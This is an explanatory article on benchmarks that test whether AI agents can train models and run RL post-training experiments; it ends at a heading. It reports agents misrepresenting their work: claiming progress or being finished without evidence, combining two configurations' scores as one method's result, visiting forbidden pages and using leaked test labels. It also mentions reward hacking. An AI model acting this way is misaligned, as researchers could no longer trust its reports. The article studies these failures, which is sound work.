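# AI agents on benchmarks that require training models, and their readiness to run RL post-training experiments

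## The steps of an RL post-training experiment and the tests that cover them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, files and web search. Several research groups have built benchmarks that give an agent a computer, one or more graphics processors (GPUs) and a time limit, and require it to write and run code that trains another model. The scores are relevant to whether a researcher could give an agent a reinforcement-learning experiment, leave it unattended overnight, and get back a result they can trust.

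An agent's scaffold is the software around its model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a scaffold runs. The scaffold passes the current context to the model, executes any tool call in the reply, appends the result to the context and repeats. It also handles permissions and compresses the context. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and changing either can change the score.

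Agents in these tests mostly train small models. Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not learned to follow instructions, and which often fails test questions because it does not answer in the expected format. Post-training is all later training, and the post-trained version that the developer releases is the instruct model.

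### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in a worked answer more probable, given the question. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own sampled answers. A reward function, which is either code or another model, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

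*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and RL with one formula. In both, each training step follows the gradient of the log-probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method the paper introduced, the coefficient depends on the reward and is negative for a poor answer, which makes that answer less likely. SFT therefore needs a supply of good answers, whereas RL needs only a way to recognise them. But RL has to generate new answers throughout training, and its data change as the model changes.

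Reward functions can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rules, one rewarding a correct result and the other rewarding the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The first rule checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming by running test cases. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited through reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

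DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using RL, with no SFT beforehand. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the full DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of example conversations before applying RL. An agent that can choose its own training method must also decide whether to run SFT before RL.

### GRPO step by step

GRPO begins with one question and samples a group of *G* answers from the current model. The reward function gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The method then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields an advantage for each answer:

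$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Finally, it updates the weights to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

Suppose a model answers one school problem eight times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for right-or-wrong rewards with *k* correct answers out of *G* as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and the update pushes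 the model more strongly toward each correct answer than away from each wrong one.

If the eight answers are all correct or all wrong, every score equals the mean (1 or 0, respectively), so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, although generating the answers took just as much GPU time.

Bay and Yearick call a group of sampled answers silent when all of them are right or all of them are wrong, which gives accuracy-only GRPO no learning signal. The probability of a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where *p* is the model's chance of solving the question and *G* is the group size. With groups of eight, under 1% of groups are silent for a question the model solves half the time, compared with about 66% for a question it solves 5% of the time. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the silent share at 44%. Anyone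 setting up a GRPO run therefore has to choose questions of suitable difficulty for the model. If a base model never writes its answer where the checker looks, it scores zero on every question and accuracy-only GRPO cannot improve it. A format reward or a short stage of SFT can solve this problem.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far each update moves the model. For clipping, the training code computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. Once that ratio moves beyond a set band in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Published settings vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL weight of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 answers and a weight of 0.001. Among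 the method's variants, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

### A small experiment

An RL post-training experiment might test how penalizing long answers changes a model's accuracy and reasoning. A researcher could train a base model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The reward would be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researcher would then train a second copy of the same base model on the same questions with the same settings, but subtract 0.2 from the reward of any answer longer than 300 tokens. On problems that neither model has seen, the researcher would compare how many each solves, how long their answers are, and whether the shorter answers leave out padding or reasoning steps.

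This change affects training more than its size suggests because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Consider a group in which all eight answers are correct and three are too long. Under the first reward function, every answer has an advantage of zero, so the group does not contribute to learning. Under the second, the five short answers get an advantage of about +0.77 and the three long ones about −1.29. A penalty of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Groups in which every answer is wrong can also produce nonzero advantages, which reward the model for short wrong answers. Early in training, when few answers are right, the second model may learn to be short well before it learns to be correct. Final accuracy alone would not show a researcher whether this happened.

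DeepSeek-AI made a change of this type to stop R1 from mixing languages, adding a reward equal to the share of words that were in the target language. The reward made the reasoning more readable but, in a separate comparison, slightly lowered the model's performance.

Experiments of this size are cheap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 7,000 mathematics samples for $42, using four A40 GPUs within a 24-hour limit. The model had already been trained to reason using a larger model, so it started well ahead of a base model. Six such runs, three for each of two reward functions, would cost about $250.

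The work divides into seven steps:

1. Turn the description into code. The agent needs a program that loads the questions, samples answers, scores them and applies the GRPO update. Small errors matter here: a checker that treats "1,000" and "1000" as different answers will punish the model for being right.
2. Train to a metric. The program has to run within the memory and time available, raise accuracy above that of the base model, and leave behind a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that loads.
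3. Improve and debug a long run. Generation may turn out too slow, or a process may die after five hours. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, point out that when a model learns from long exchanges with a computer, the division of GPUs between generating and training largely decides how many updates fit in the time.
4. Choose a method. With a free hand, an agent can pick SFT, GRPO or one after the other, along with the data and the group size. In the example the researcher has already chosen GRPO. An agent that quietly switches to SFT because it raises accuracy has answered a different question.
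5. Keep RL stable. Someone has to watch the reward, the answer length and the share of silent groups, and step in when they go wrong. Clipping alone can cause trouble: *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low limit cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and a high one may make training unstable.
6. Evaluate honestly. Both models need the same prompts and sampling settings, on questions that are absent from the training data. Test questions or answers in the training data are contamination, and they make the score worthless as evidence.
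7. Repeat. RL samples at random, so one training run per reward function cannot separate the effect of the reward from luck.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) treats choosing a plan and carrying it out as separate abilities in its analysis of agents. The distinction also matters when interpreting benchmark results, because an agent can score well on a test that leaves the method open without ever running RL.

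### Which tests cover which steps

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) largely tests the first step. It requires agents to rebuild the experiments of published machine-learning papers without the original code. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests training a model to score well on a metric, using past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. *RE-Bench*, from the research organisation METR, sets research-engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted.

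PostTrainBench is closer to the example because an agent receives a base model and a target test and may use any post-training method. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) also uses a smaller version, PostTrainBench-Lite, which follows a setting from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents post-train models on a much larger budget, and the evaluation adds human ratings.

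Two benchmarks test RL directly. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, which range from training against fixed rules to RL in which the model acts in an environment and learns from what happens. One of the six tasks in Singularity-Bench prohibits SFT, so an agent can improve the model only through RL. Another Singularity-Bench task, on pretraining, tests the long-run step.

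| Benchmark | Steps it mainly tests | Hardware | Time limit | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | Description to code | One A10 GPU for the final rerun | Open for the agent; rerun capped at 12 hours | Weighted share of requirements met |
| MLE-bench, by Chan and colleagues | Train to a metric | One A10 GPU | 24 hours | Share of attempts that earn a medal |
| RE-Bench, by METR | Improve and debug a long run | H100 GPUs, number varies by task | 8 hours | 0 at the starting solution, 1 at the reference solution |
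| PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues | Train to a metric; choose a method; evaluate honestly | One H100 GPU | 10 hours | Weighted average over seven target tests |
| PostTrainBench-Lite, as run by Gao and colleagues | Same as PostTrainBench | One GPU | 5 hours | 0 at the base model, 1 at the instruct model |
| *RSI Arena* | Train to a metric; choose a method | 1,000 GPU-hours per agent | Set by the GPU-hours | Progress toward NVIDIA's instruct model; human ratings |
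| Agent^2 RL-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | Choose a method; keep RL stable | Isolated workspace | Fixed budget | Trained model's score from a grading service |
| Singularity-Bench, RL task, by Zhou and colleagues | Description to code; improve a long run; keep RL stable | Four GB300 GPUs | 12 hours | Mean share of coding tasks solved on two held-out sets |
| Singularity-Bench, pretraining task | Improve and debug a long run | Four GB300 GPUs | 12 hours | Prediction error on private text |

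Most of these tests score the final model or its predictions. The example experiment is meant to reliably measure the difference between two models, and an agent could be good at training a high-scoring model but careless about measuring that difference. PaperBench comes closest to grading a comparison. For instance, one of its requirements is that the agent's own results show accuracy falling when a particular component of a method is removed.

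The last step is tested even less. Chan and colleagues run each agent at least three times per competition, and Rank and colleagues do the same for the leading agents on each pairing of base model and target test. Those repeats measure how much the agent's results vary, not whether the agent would think to repeat its own training runs. Where the score depends only on the final model, an agent would gain nothing by spending half its hours on a second random seed.

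## Rebuilding a paper's code and results: PaperBench

PaperBench uses published research to test the first step of an RL experiment, which is turning a description into code. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released it in April 2025. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of them Spotlights or Orals, the conference's two categories for standout work.

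An agent receives one paper, plus clarifications from its authors, and has to write the code for the paper's experiments from scratch. It may browse the web, but it may not use the authors' own code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden pages, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and set the scores for those violations to zero.

### How PaperBench scores a replication

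The agent's submission must include a script that runs every experiment. After the agent finishes, the benchmark's software copies the submission to a fresh machine with an A10 GPU and runs the script, so graders can tell results that the code produced from numbers that the agent typed into a file. In the 2025 tests, the script could run for up to 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which is too short even for a small GRPO run like Dang and Ngo's.

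A rubric for each paper lists what a full replication would contain. Two engineers drafted it and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. The agent never sees the rubric. Across the 20 papers there are 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. They come in three kinds:

- A code requirement (3,674 of them) passes if the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
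- An execution requirement (4,076) passes if the rerun carried out a particular step, such as evaluating a method on every dataset and recording the scores.
- A result requirement (566) passes if the output of the rerun agrees with one of the paper's findings.

The requirements form a tree with the whole paper at the top. Each requirement passes or fails, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. The score at the top is the replication score, and a model's PaperBench score is its average replication score over the 20 papers. Because each paper counts equally, a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations has no more weight than any other, even though it accounts for 1,815 of the execution requirements.

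Suppose that the length-penalty experiment on GSM8K were one of the papers. A small rubric for it might look like this, with the outcome of one imaginary submission:

| Branch (weight) | Requirement (weight) | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | GRPO update (2) | Code | Pass |
| Method (2) | Answer checker (1) | Code | Fail |
| Method (2) | Length penalty (1) | Code | Pass |
| Training (1) | Model without penalty trained and tested (1) | Execution | Pass |
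| Training (1) | Model with penalty trained and tested (1) | Execution | Fail |
| Finding (1) | The penalty shortens answers (1) | Result | Fail |

The method branch scores (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, the training branch 0.5 and the finding branch 0. The replication score is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.5$$

So the agent gets 50% for an experiment that found nothing. Its actual result is worse than that score suggests, because a faulty answer checker would probably have spoiled the one training run that passed. Starace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their rubrics, which place requirements after the ones they build on but do not record the exact dependencies.

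Grading a submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a language model as the judge. The judge grades one requirement at a time. If the submission is too long to read whole, it sees only the ten files it ranked most relevant. To test such judges, Starace and colleagues graded replications of five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge they chose, agreed with the human grades 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing, and cost about $66 per submission.

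The judge, o3-mini, was least reliable on code. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false passes and missed passes and equals 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.72 for code requirements, compared with 0.82 for execution and 0.94 for results. This weakness matters for RL because serious mistakes can be very small. For example, a flipped sign in the advantage would make a model worse with every update, even though the surrounding code would look fine.

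### Agents in 2025 wrote code but rarely matched results

In the main 2025 tests, each agent had 12 hours and one A10 GPU, and made three attempts at every paper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored under 10%. These models are now several generations old and their totals are out of date, but the split of points between the three kinds of requirement is still informative.

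| 2025 result (%) | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, iterative scaffold | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative scaffold | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative scaffold, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three human attempts, three papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

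Claude's score for code was about 50 times its score for results. With the iterative scaffold, o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for code and none for results.

Starace and colleagues built that second scaffold because most models stopped early, often claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The iterative scaffold removed the option of stopping and prompted the model at every turn to take only the next step. o1's score nearly doubled and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude's fell, perhaps because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. o1's gain came entirely from writing more code; its execution score dropped slightly, and it still matched none of the papers' results.

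Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, and they could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. At first, o1 was ahead, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

The humans also matched few results, scoring 8.9%. Reproducing a whole conference paper is much harder than running one small experiment, so a score near zero on results does not show that an agent would fail at the GSM8K example. But the humans' code score was only about eight times their result score, while the 2025 agents' result scores were much lower relative to their code scores.

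### A script can run without the model learning

This gap matters more for RL than for most machine learning. An RL script can run to the end, print a reward at every step and save a checkpoint without the model having learned anything. The answer checker might reject every answer, or the questions might be so hard that no group of answers gives a training signal. Such a script could still pass an execution requirement, because the training ran and the scores were recorded. It would fail a result requirement, the type on which the 2025 agents scored almost nothing.

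Four of the 20 papers are about deep RL, in which a neural network learns by acting in an environment such as a game or a robot simulation:

- *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*
- *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*
- *RICE*, on using explanations to get past bottlenecks in RL training
- *SAPG*, on a policy-gradient method that splits up the data and combines it again

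A fifth paper examines direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new answers during training. None of the 20 papers trains a language model with GRPO or anything close to it. PaperBench is therefore indirect evidence about RL post-training, because it tests the reading and coding involved but on different algorithms.

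Agents did worse on the four RL papers than on the other 16. Based on the per-paper scores in PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 14% on the RL papers and 21% on the others, while o1 with the iterative scaffold averaged 18% and 26%. Claude's two lowest scores were on *SAPG* (5.4%) and the forgetting paper (9.3%). Four papers are too few to conclude that RL was the cause. These scores also mostly measure code, because only 123 of the four papers' 1,182 requirements concern results.

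### Newer scores, and which version they are for

OpenAI also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code requirements. It needs no GPU, and the judge costs about $10 per paper. The submission in the worked example would score 75% on Code-Dev. Code-Dev scores are weak predictors of full-benchmark scores, with a correlation of only 0.48 for o1.

The two versions are easy to confuse. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen group published a table with a row labelled "PaperBench" that lists 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen states only in a note below the table that these are Code-Dev scores, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The comparable 2025 score is o1's 43.4%.

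Agents evidently now write most of the code that the rubrics call for, but the grading and contamination could both be inflating the scores. Qwen used a different judge from OpenAI's, and Code-Dev relies entirely on the kind of requirement that o3-mini graded least accurately. The original code for almost all of the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have learned it in pretraining.

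Scores on the full benchmark are much lower. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), an October study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, used three of the PaperBench papers. GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 31.8%. These averages are rough because each agent made nine attempts, of which only four of Astra's and seven of Fable's have a score. The requested working times ranged from 5 minutes to 3.3 hours, so the agents had much less time than in 2025. The reruns were limited to four hours on an H100, and the judge was a different model, GPT-6 Luna.

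GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on the code-only version and 31.8% on the full benchmark. The two evaluations used different papers, time limits and judges, so the whole difference can't be attributed to trouble with running experiments. The full scores also have no published breakdown by kind of requirement, so they don't show how often these agents match a paper's results.

Script run times do suggest progress on execution. Six of the 19 scripts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reran and graded were still running at the four-hour limit, while in 2025 the average script ran for 5.5 minutes on a slower GPU. A long-running script may be stuck or badly written, but newer agents seem at least to be submitting experiments of a realistic length.

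### ResearchGym: improving on a paper without seeing its method

PaperBench gives the agent a full description of the method, but *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does not. It uses five papers from major 2025 conferences, keeping each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines (the existing methods the paper set out to beat) but removing the paper's own method. The agent has to come up with a method, implement it and beat the best baseline. InnovatorBench, a different benchmark, has a software environment that is also called ResearchGym.

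The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which usually apply the same method to another dataset or setting. Each task has one main sub-task. The papers' own evaluation code produces the scores, so no model has to act as judge. To check the set-up, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing methods back and got close to the published results.

Only one of the five tasks involves RL, and it concerns the replay buffer, a store of past experience that an RL program keeps learning from. The withheld method uses a generative model to add synthetic experience to the buffer. As in PaperBench, the task involves training a policy in simulated environments rather than post-training a language model.

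The main agent ran on GPT-5, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run, and made three attempts at each task. It obtained a valid score on 26.5% of the sub-tasks. It obtained one on the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, but beat the baseline there in only one run. In that run, the task was to explain the predictions of time-series models, and the agent beat the baseline by 11.5% and outscored the withheld method. Both comparisons average two metrics, and the agent remained below the baseline on one of those metrics.

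GPT-5 scored far below the baseline on the RL task. The score is the average return, which is the average total reward the trained policy collects per episode. GPT-5's three runs averaged 580 and the best reached 1,407, compared with 3,395 for the baseline and 4,102 for the withheld method. GPT-5 also spent less on this task than on any other, using an average of $1.62 of its $10 budget on the main sub-task.

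Two commercial scaffolds did better on the RL task but did not reach the baseline. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex reached about 50% of the withheld method's return, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 22%. Across the benchmark, Codex completed 63% of sub-tasks and Claude Code 43%, although these agents had twice the time and money.

All of these models predate the agents now in use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September review, warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform. ResearchGym's percentages are therefore not estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Its accounts of how runs failed are more useful because they describe mistakes that a researcher can look for in any agent's work.

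### Why the ResearchGym runs failed

To test whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the withheld method's main idea and reran each task. On the RL task, the agent understood the hint and wrote a sensible plan, but its generative model never produced any experience, so the buffer contained no synthetic examples at any checkpoint. Training continued anyway, and the final return was 71, worse than the average without the hint.

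This is an example of an RL script running without learning, and the agent failed to notice. When returns were near zero, it wrote that they "should improve substantially". Later, when the average return was about 17, it described its pipeline as "in strong state". It made each remark after changing code or starting a job, before there was any new result to support it.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than having them. The evidence is fairly thin, because only one run per task included a hint, and the hint did help on a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens. The agent's best score without the hint was 49% of the withheld method's score. With the hint it reached 83%, which was still below the baseline. But the failures of execution are the relevant ones for someone who already knows which experiment to run.

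Several failures involved poor supervision of a training run. In another variant, where the agent could launch jobs in parallel, it started three on the RL task, saw empty logs, assumed that the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. It ended with a return of zero on all 11 random seeds. Claude Code made the opposite mistake on another task and lost most of a working day. Its training job had crashed, and the log had not changed since 12:57 p.m. Claude Code checked the log at least six times that evening and noted that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer.

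More time did not help much. GPT-5's scores usually levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

The agents were also careless about comparisons. They often changed several things at once, or altered the evaluation between attempts, so they could not tell whether a change had helped. They started compute-heavy runs before checking that the code was correct, and left too little time for controlled comparisons. On a task about matching images and text, Claude Code reported the image-to-text score of one configuration and the text-to-image score of another as the results of a single method. Each configuration scored 0.1% in the direction not reported. In the length-penalty experiment, the same mistake would be reporting one checkpoint's accuracy with another's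 answer length.

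## Training models for Kaggle competitions: MLE-bench

MLE-bench sets a more routine task than ResearchGym. The agent gets a dataset and a metric and has to train a model that scores well, which is the second step of an RL experiment. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024. Each of its 75 tasks is a past Kaggle competition, in which teams submitted predictions for examples whose labels the organisers had withheld. They range from spotting cacti in aerial photographs to predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade.

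### How a past competition becomes a task

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions. They excluded those organised by Kaggle's users, which get less vetting, leaving 586. They then checked by hand whether each was relevant to current machine learning and whether they could reproduce its grading. They rated 22 of the final 75 as low-complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Another 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high. The 22 low-complexity competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, a version that is cheaper to run.

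Kaggle often keeps the test labels private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data. They checked that the competition's example submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets, so that agents' scores could reasonably be compared with human scores.

The agent has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. A validation server checks the file's format but gives no score, so the agent has to hold back some of the training data to test its model. The predictions must come from a model the agent has trained, not from its own knowledge, and the agent may not look up solutions. One program checks the agent's logs for violations. Another compares the agent's code with 50 top public notebooks from the competition and disqualifies anything more than 60% similar.

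### How MLE-bench awards medals

MLE-bench looks up where the agent's score would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard, then applies Kaggle's medal rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
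| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 places earn gold (10 places plus 0.2% of 2,000), the rest of the top 100 earn silver, and the rest of the top 200 earn bronze. An agent whose model scores 0.912 would get a bronze if the team in 100th place scored 0.915 and the team in 200th scored 0.910. With only 200 teams, bronze would stop at 80th place, and an agent in 150th would get no medal.

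The headline figure is the percentage of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. This is a demanding measure in one respect, since only nine people had won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions when Chan and colleagues checked. But agents have newer tools than many of the original entrants had, so a medal in an old competition may now be easier to win. On some tasks, tiny differences in score also determine whether an attempt earns a medal. OpenAI lists three Lite competitions, two on tabular data and one on toxic comments, where the top and median scores are nearly the same.

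### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, the best agent was o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, or about 13 of the 75 competitions. Only 83% of its submissions were valid, although it could have checked them on the server without penalty.

Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, both general-purpose scaffolds. Agents using OpenHands or MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out. With all three scaffolds, agents sometimes ended the run by starting jobs that filled the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely accounted for how long their code would take.

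OpenAI keeps an official table of results submitted by other groups. These entries, as the table stood in April 2026, show how quickly the scores rose:

| Scaffold | Model | Date | Hours | Lite (%) | All 75 (%) | Marked for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | Oct 2024 | 24 | 35.9 | 17.1 | No |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 24 | 48.2 | 22.4 | No |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 24 | 55.0 | 31.6 | No |
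| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | Sep 2025 | 12 | 68.2 | 35.1 | No |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 24 | 62.1 | 43.6 | No |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dec 2025 | 24 | 75.8 | 59.6 | No |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | Feb 2026 | 12 | 80.3 | 61.3 | No |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | Feb 2026 | 24 | 77.3 | 62.7 | Yes |
| Disarray | Four models | Feb 2026 | 24 | 90.9 | 77.8 | Yes |

Disarray, the leader, combines Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Its score of 77.78% equals medals in about 58 of the 75 competitions. All four models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the table probably understates what a good scaffold could do with a current model.

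### What the "Known Leakage" mark means

Disarray and LoongFlow have a mark in a column headed "Known Leakage". Some tasks accidentally reveal their answers, and since late April 2025 OpenAI has marked entries whose developers report that their agent used leaked test labels. Because the marks depend on these reports, an unmarked agent might have found a leak that its developers didn't notice or mention.

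OpenAI lists four competitions with such leaks. In one, the task is to predict whether a Reddit request for a free pizza succeeded, and a field naming the giver reveals the outcome. In a gesture-recognition competition, files supplied with the test data leak labels. Similar files make a perfect or nearly perfect score easy to get in the other two competitions, on smartphone positioning and kidney images.

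Four of the 75 competitions account for at most 5.3 percentage points of an agent's score. If Disarray won a medal on all four in every run, and each of those medals depended on a leak, its score without them would be about 72.4%, still well above the 61.3% of the best unmarked entries. Under the same assumptions, LoongFlow's score would be 57.3%, below those entries. These estimates assume that the agents used no leaks beyond the four on the list. Disarray's source code is not public, which makes this assumption harder to check.

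Contamination is a separate problem, because a model's pretraining data may have included the winning solutions. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this helped GPT-4o. It did no better on competitions whose pages and discussions seemed familiar to its base model, and rewriting the descriptions to disguise the competitions lowered its medal rate only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They did not claim the same for later models, whose training data could include more of the solutions and more discussion of the benchmark itself.

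### How search scaffolds raise scores

AIDE treats a competition as a search through possible programs. The model drafts several complete solutions, and AIDE runs each one and records its score on held-out data. AIDE then selects a program and prompts the model to fix it if it crashed, or improve it if it ran. Each new program becomes a branch of a tree, which could grow to 500 programs in the original tests.

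*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., NeurIPS 2025) separates this process into operators, which are ways of producing a new program, such as drafting, debugging and improving, and a search policy, which determines which program to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it mostly continues from the best program so far. As alternatives, the paper tests Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends time on less explored branches, and an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of programs and can combine two of them.

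Changing the search policy made little difference while the agents still used AIDE's operators. With better operators, the choice of policy mattered more, and the best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. A search policy can only choose among the programs the model writes. If the debugging prompt allows one attempt at a fix, without letting the model inspect logs or run a small test, most of even a better policy's choices will be between broken programs.

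Scores in the official table also vary with the scaffold when the listed model stays the same. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored 22.4% and AIDE scored 17.1%. Famou-Agent rose from 43.6% to 59.6% between October and December 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro listed as its model both times. More time helps too, as PiEvolve, another scaffold, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24. Someone who plans to use Claude Code or Codex CLI for an RL experiment therefore can't predict their agent's performance from a specialised Kaggle scaffold's score.

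Repeated attempts have a similar effect to search. Chan and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition earns a medal, given that *c* out of *n* recorded attempts did:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* attempts drawn from the *n* failed. If an agent won a medal in 2 of 16 attempts, a single attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. With eight attempts, the chance is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. But one medal among the *k* attempts is enough to count as a success, and in practice someone would have to identify the good attempt without seeing the test labels.

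That choice is difficult because validation scores depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and chance gives their validation scores a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The program with the highest validation score will get about 92.5% on the validation data but about 90% on new data. For this reason or a similar one, AIDE sometimes replaced a medal-winning program with a worse one, so GPT-4o's medal count occasionally fell over time. Toledo and colleagues also found that their agents would have won more medals if they could have chosen the final program by its test score.

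Search of this kind depends on quick feedback. If a classifier takes ten minutes to train, an agent can try 144 versions in 24 hours, one after another. A GRPO run like Dang and Ngo's can take the whole day, so the agent could try only one. An agent could still search over short trial runs, but an early rise in reward may come from the model learning the answer format and may be a poor predictor of its final accuracy.

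### MLE-Bench Revised

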